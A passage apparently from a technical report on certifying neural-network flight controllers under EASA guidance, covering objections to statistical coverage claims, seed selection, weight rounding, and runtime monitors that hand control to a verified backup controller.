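These views come from a few specialists, several of them from one company. They do not show what share of safety engineers would sign a claim of 99.9% coverage, or whether a regulator would approve a control loop on the basis of such a claim.

### Objections to probabilistic claims

The most serious objection is that a percentage means little if the applicant does not state the distribution behind it. Applicants can answer this by stating the distribution and defending it, as they do for wind in automatic landing. EASA considers this hard because reliable information about how frequently conditions occur is often missing. The objection therefore rules out an unexplained percentage, but not every statistical claim.

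Another objection is that a bug in the simulator or the calibration program could make the stated coverage wrong. According to EASA's 2026 status paper, an AI-based tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing that it is trustworthy, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Calibration comes close to this kind of verification for a surrogate model. An engineer can train the surrogate with any software and then test the finished set on fresh trajectories, so the coverage claim depends on the simulator and a short program that counts misses.

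A sound tool is usually a much larger program, and its proof is only as reliable as its code. Agreement between independently written tools is a partial check. CORA and CROWN-Reach both found a proof for the quadrotor.

A third complaint is that random methods give a different result each time. Recording the random seed makes the calculation repeatable, but it does not prevent an applicant from trying many seeds. A set that misses 5% of trajectories has a 4.8% chance of passing a test of 59 runs. If the applicant tries 20 seeds and reports the best result, such a set has a 63% chance of passing at least once. The authority could prevent this by choosing the seed after the applicant has submitted the final set. Alternatively, the applicant could use 405 runs, which lowers the set's chance of passing to one in a billion for one seed and one in 50 million for 20 seeds.

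Defenders of statistical methods reply that a sound proof also holds only for its model. They are right, and this matters most when engineers move the network to the aircraft's computer. Engineers often round the network's weights to save memory, and a proof for the original weights does not automatically cover the rounded ones. EASA requires applicants to show that such conversions have not harmed the network's properties. Random tests on the aircraft's computer include the effects of rounding, whereas a proof has to account for them explicitly.

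Despite this reply, a statistical claim from simulation has every weakness of the proof, because both rely on the model, and it also depends on P. Only tests on the real machine avoid relying on the model, and there are too few of them to support claims of very small failure probabilities.

### Finding failures and planning tests

Probabilistic methods are easiest to justify when nobody relies on them as proof of safety. In design screening, engineers quickly compute reachable sets for many candidate controllers and discard those whose sets come too close to a limit. An error at this stage wastes effort, but it does not put an unsafe controller into service if the chosen one still has to pass a full assessment.

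EASA suggests using optimization tools to search for inputs that make a network fail, then adding those inputs to the training data. It also advises applicants to find regions of the operating domain where errors are unusually high and to restrict or redesign the system there. Sampled trajectories near the edge of a flowpipe can help engineers choose which test flights to make.

### Runtime monitors with a verified fallback

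A monitor can remove the neural network from the core of the safety argument. EASA expects applicants to detect inputs outside the operating domain and to provide functions that keep the system safe when this happens. For a control loop, one design uses a simple backup controller and a set B of safe states from which engineers have proved that the backup keeps the aircraft safe. Starting from a state in B, each control cycle works as follows:

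1. The sensors measure the state, and the network proposes an input.
2. The monitor computes a sound bound on every state the aircraft could pass through during the cycle with that input, allowing for measurement errors and disturbances.
3. If the whole bound lies inside B, the aircraft uses the network's input.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

The previous check ensures that the aircraft is still in B when the backup takes over. The monitor does not have to analyze the network, because it receives the proposed input. It also predicts only one cycle ahead, so its bounds have little time to grow. If B, the backup and the limits on measurement error and disturbance are correct, the aircraft stays safe however badly the network performs.

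Coverage then measures how often the backup interrupts the network. If the monitor accepts every state in a flowpipe with 99.9% coverage over five seconds, the backup takes over at most about once every 83 minutes. With 95% coverage, it could take over as often as every 100 seconds. An operator might find the second system useless, but an error in either figure would make the aircraft less convenient without reducing its safety.

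Finding B and measuring the state are both difficult. A backup for 12 state variables needs its own proof, and a small B would make the monitor intervene constantly. If the aircraft estimates its position from camera images with a calibrated error bound, the safety claim again depends on ε, because the monitor can fail whenever the error exceeds that bound. EASA warns that detecting unfamiliar inputs is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings.

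Monitors can also warn people instead of switching controllers. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines a prediction model, nearest-neighbor classification and conformal prediction to monitor safety during flight tests. If the monitor misses a danger, the test crew still has its usual precautions, and a false alarm may make them abandon a maneuver. The calibration data still has to match the flights being monitored, which is particularly difficult in flight testing because the purpose is to explore conditions that nobody has flown before.
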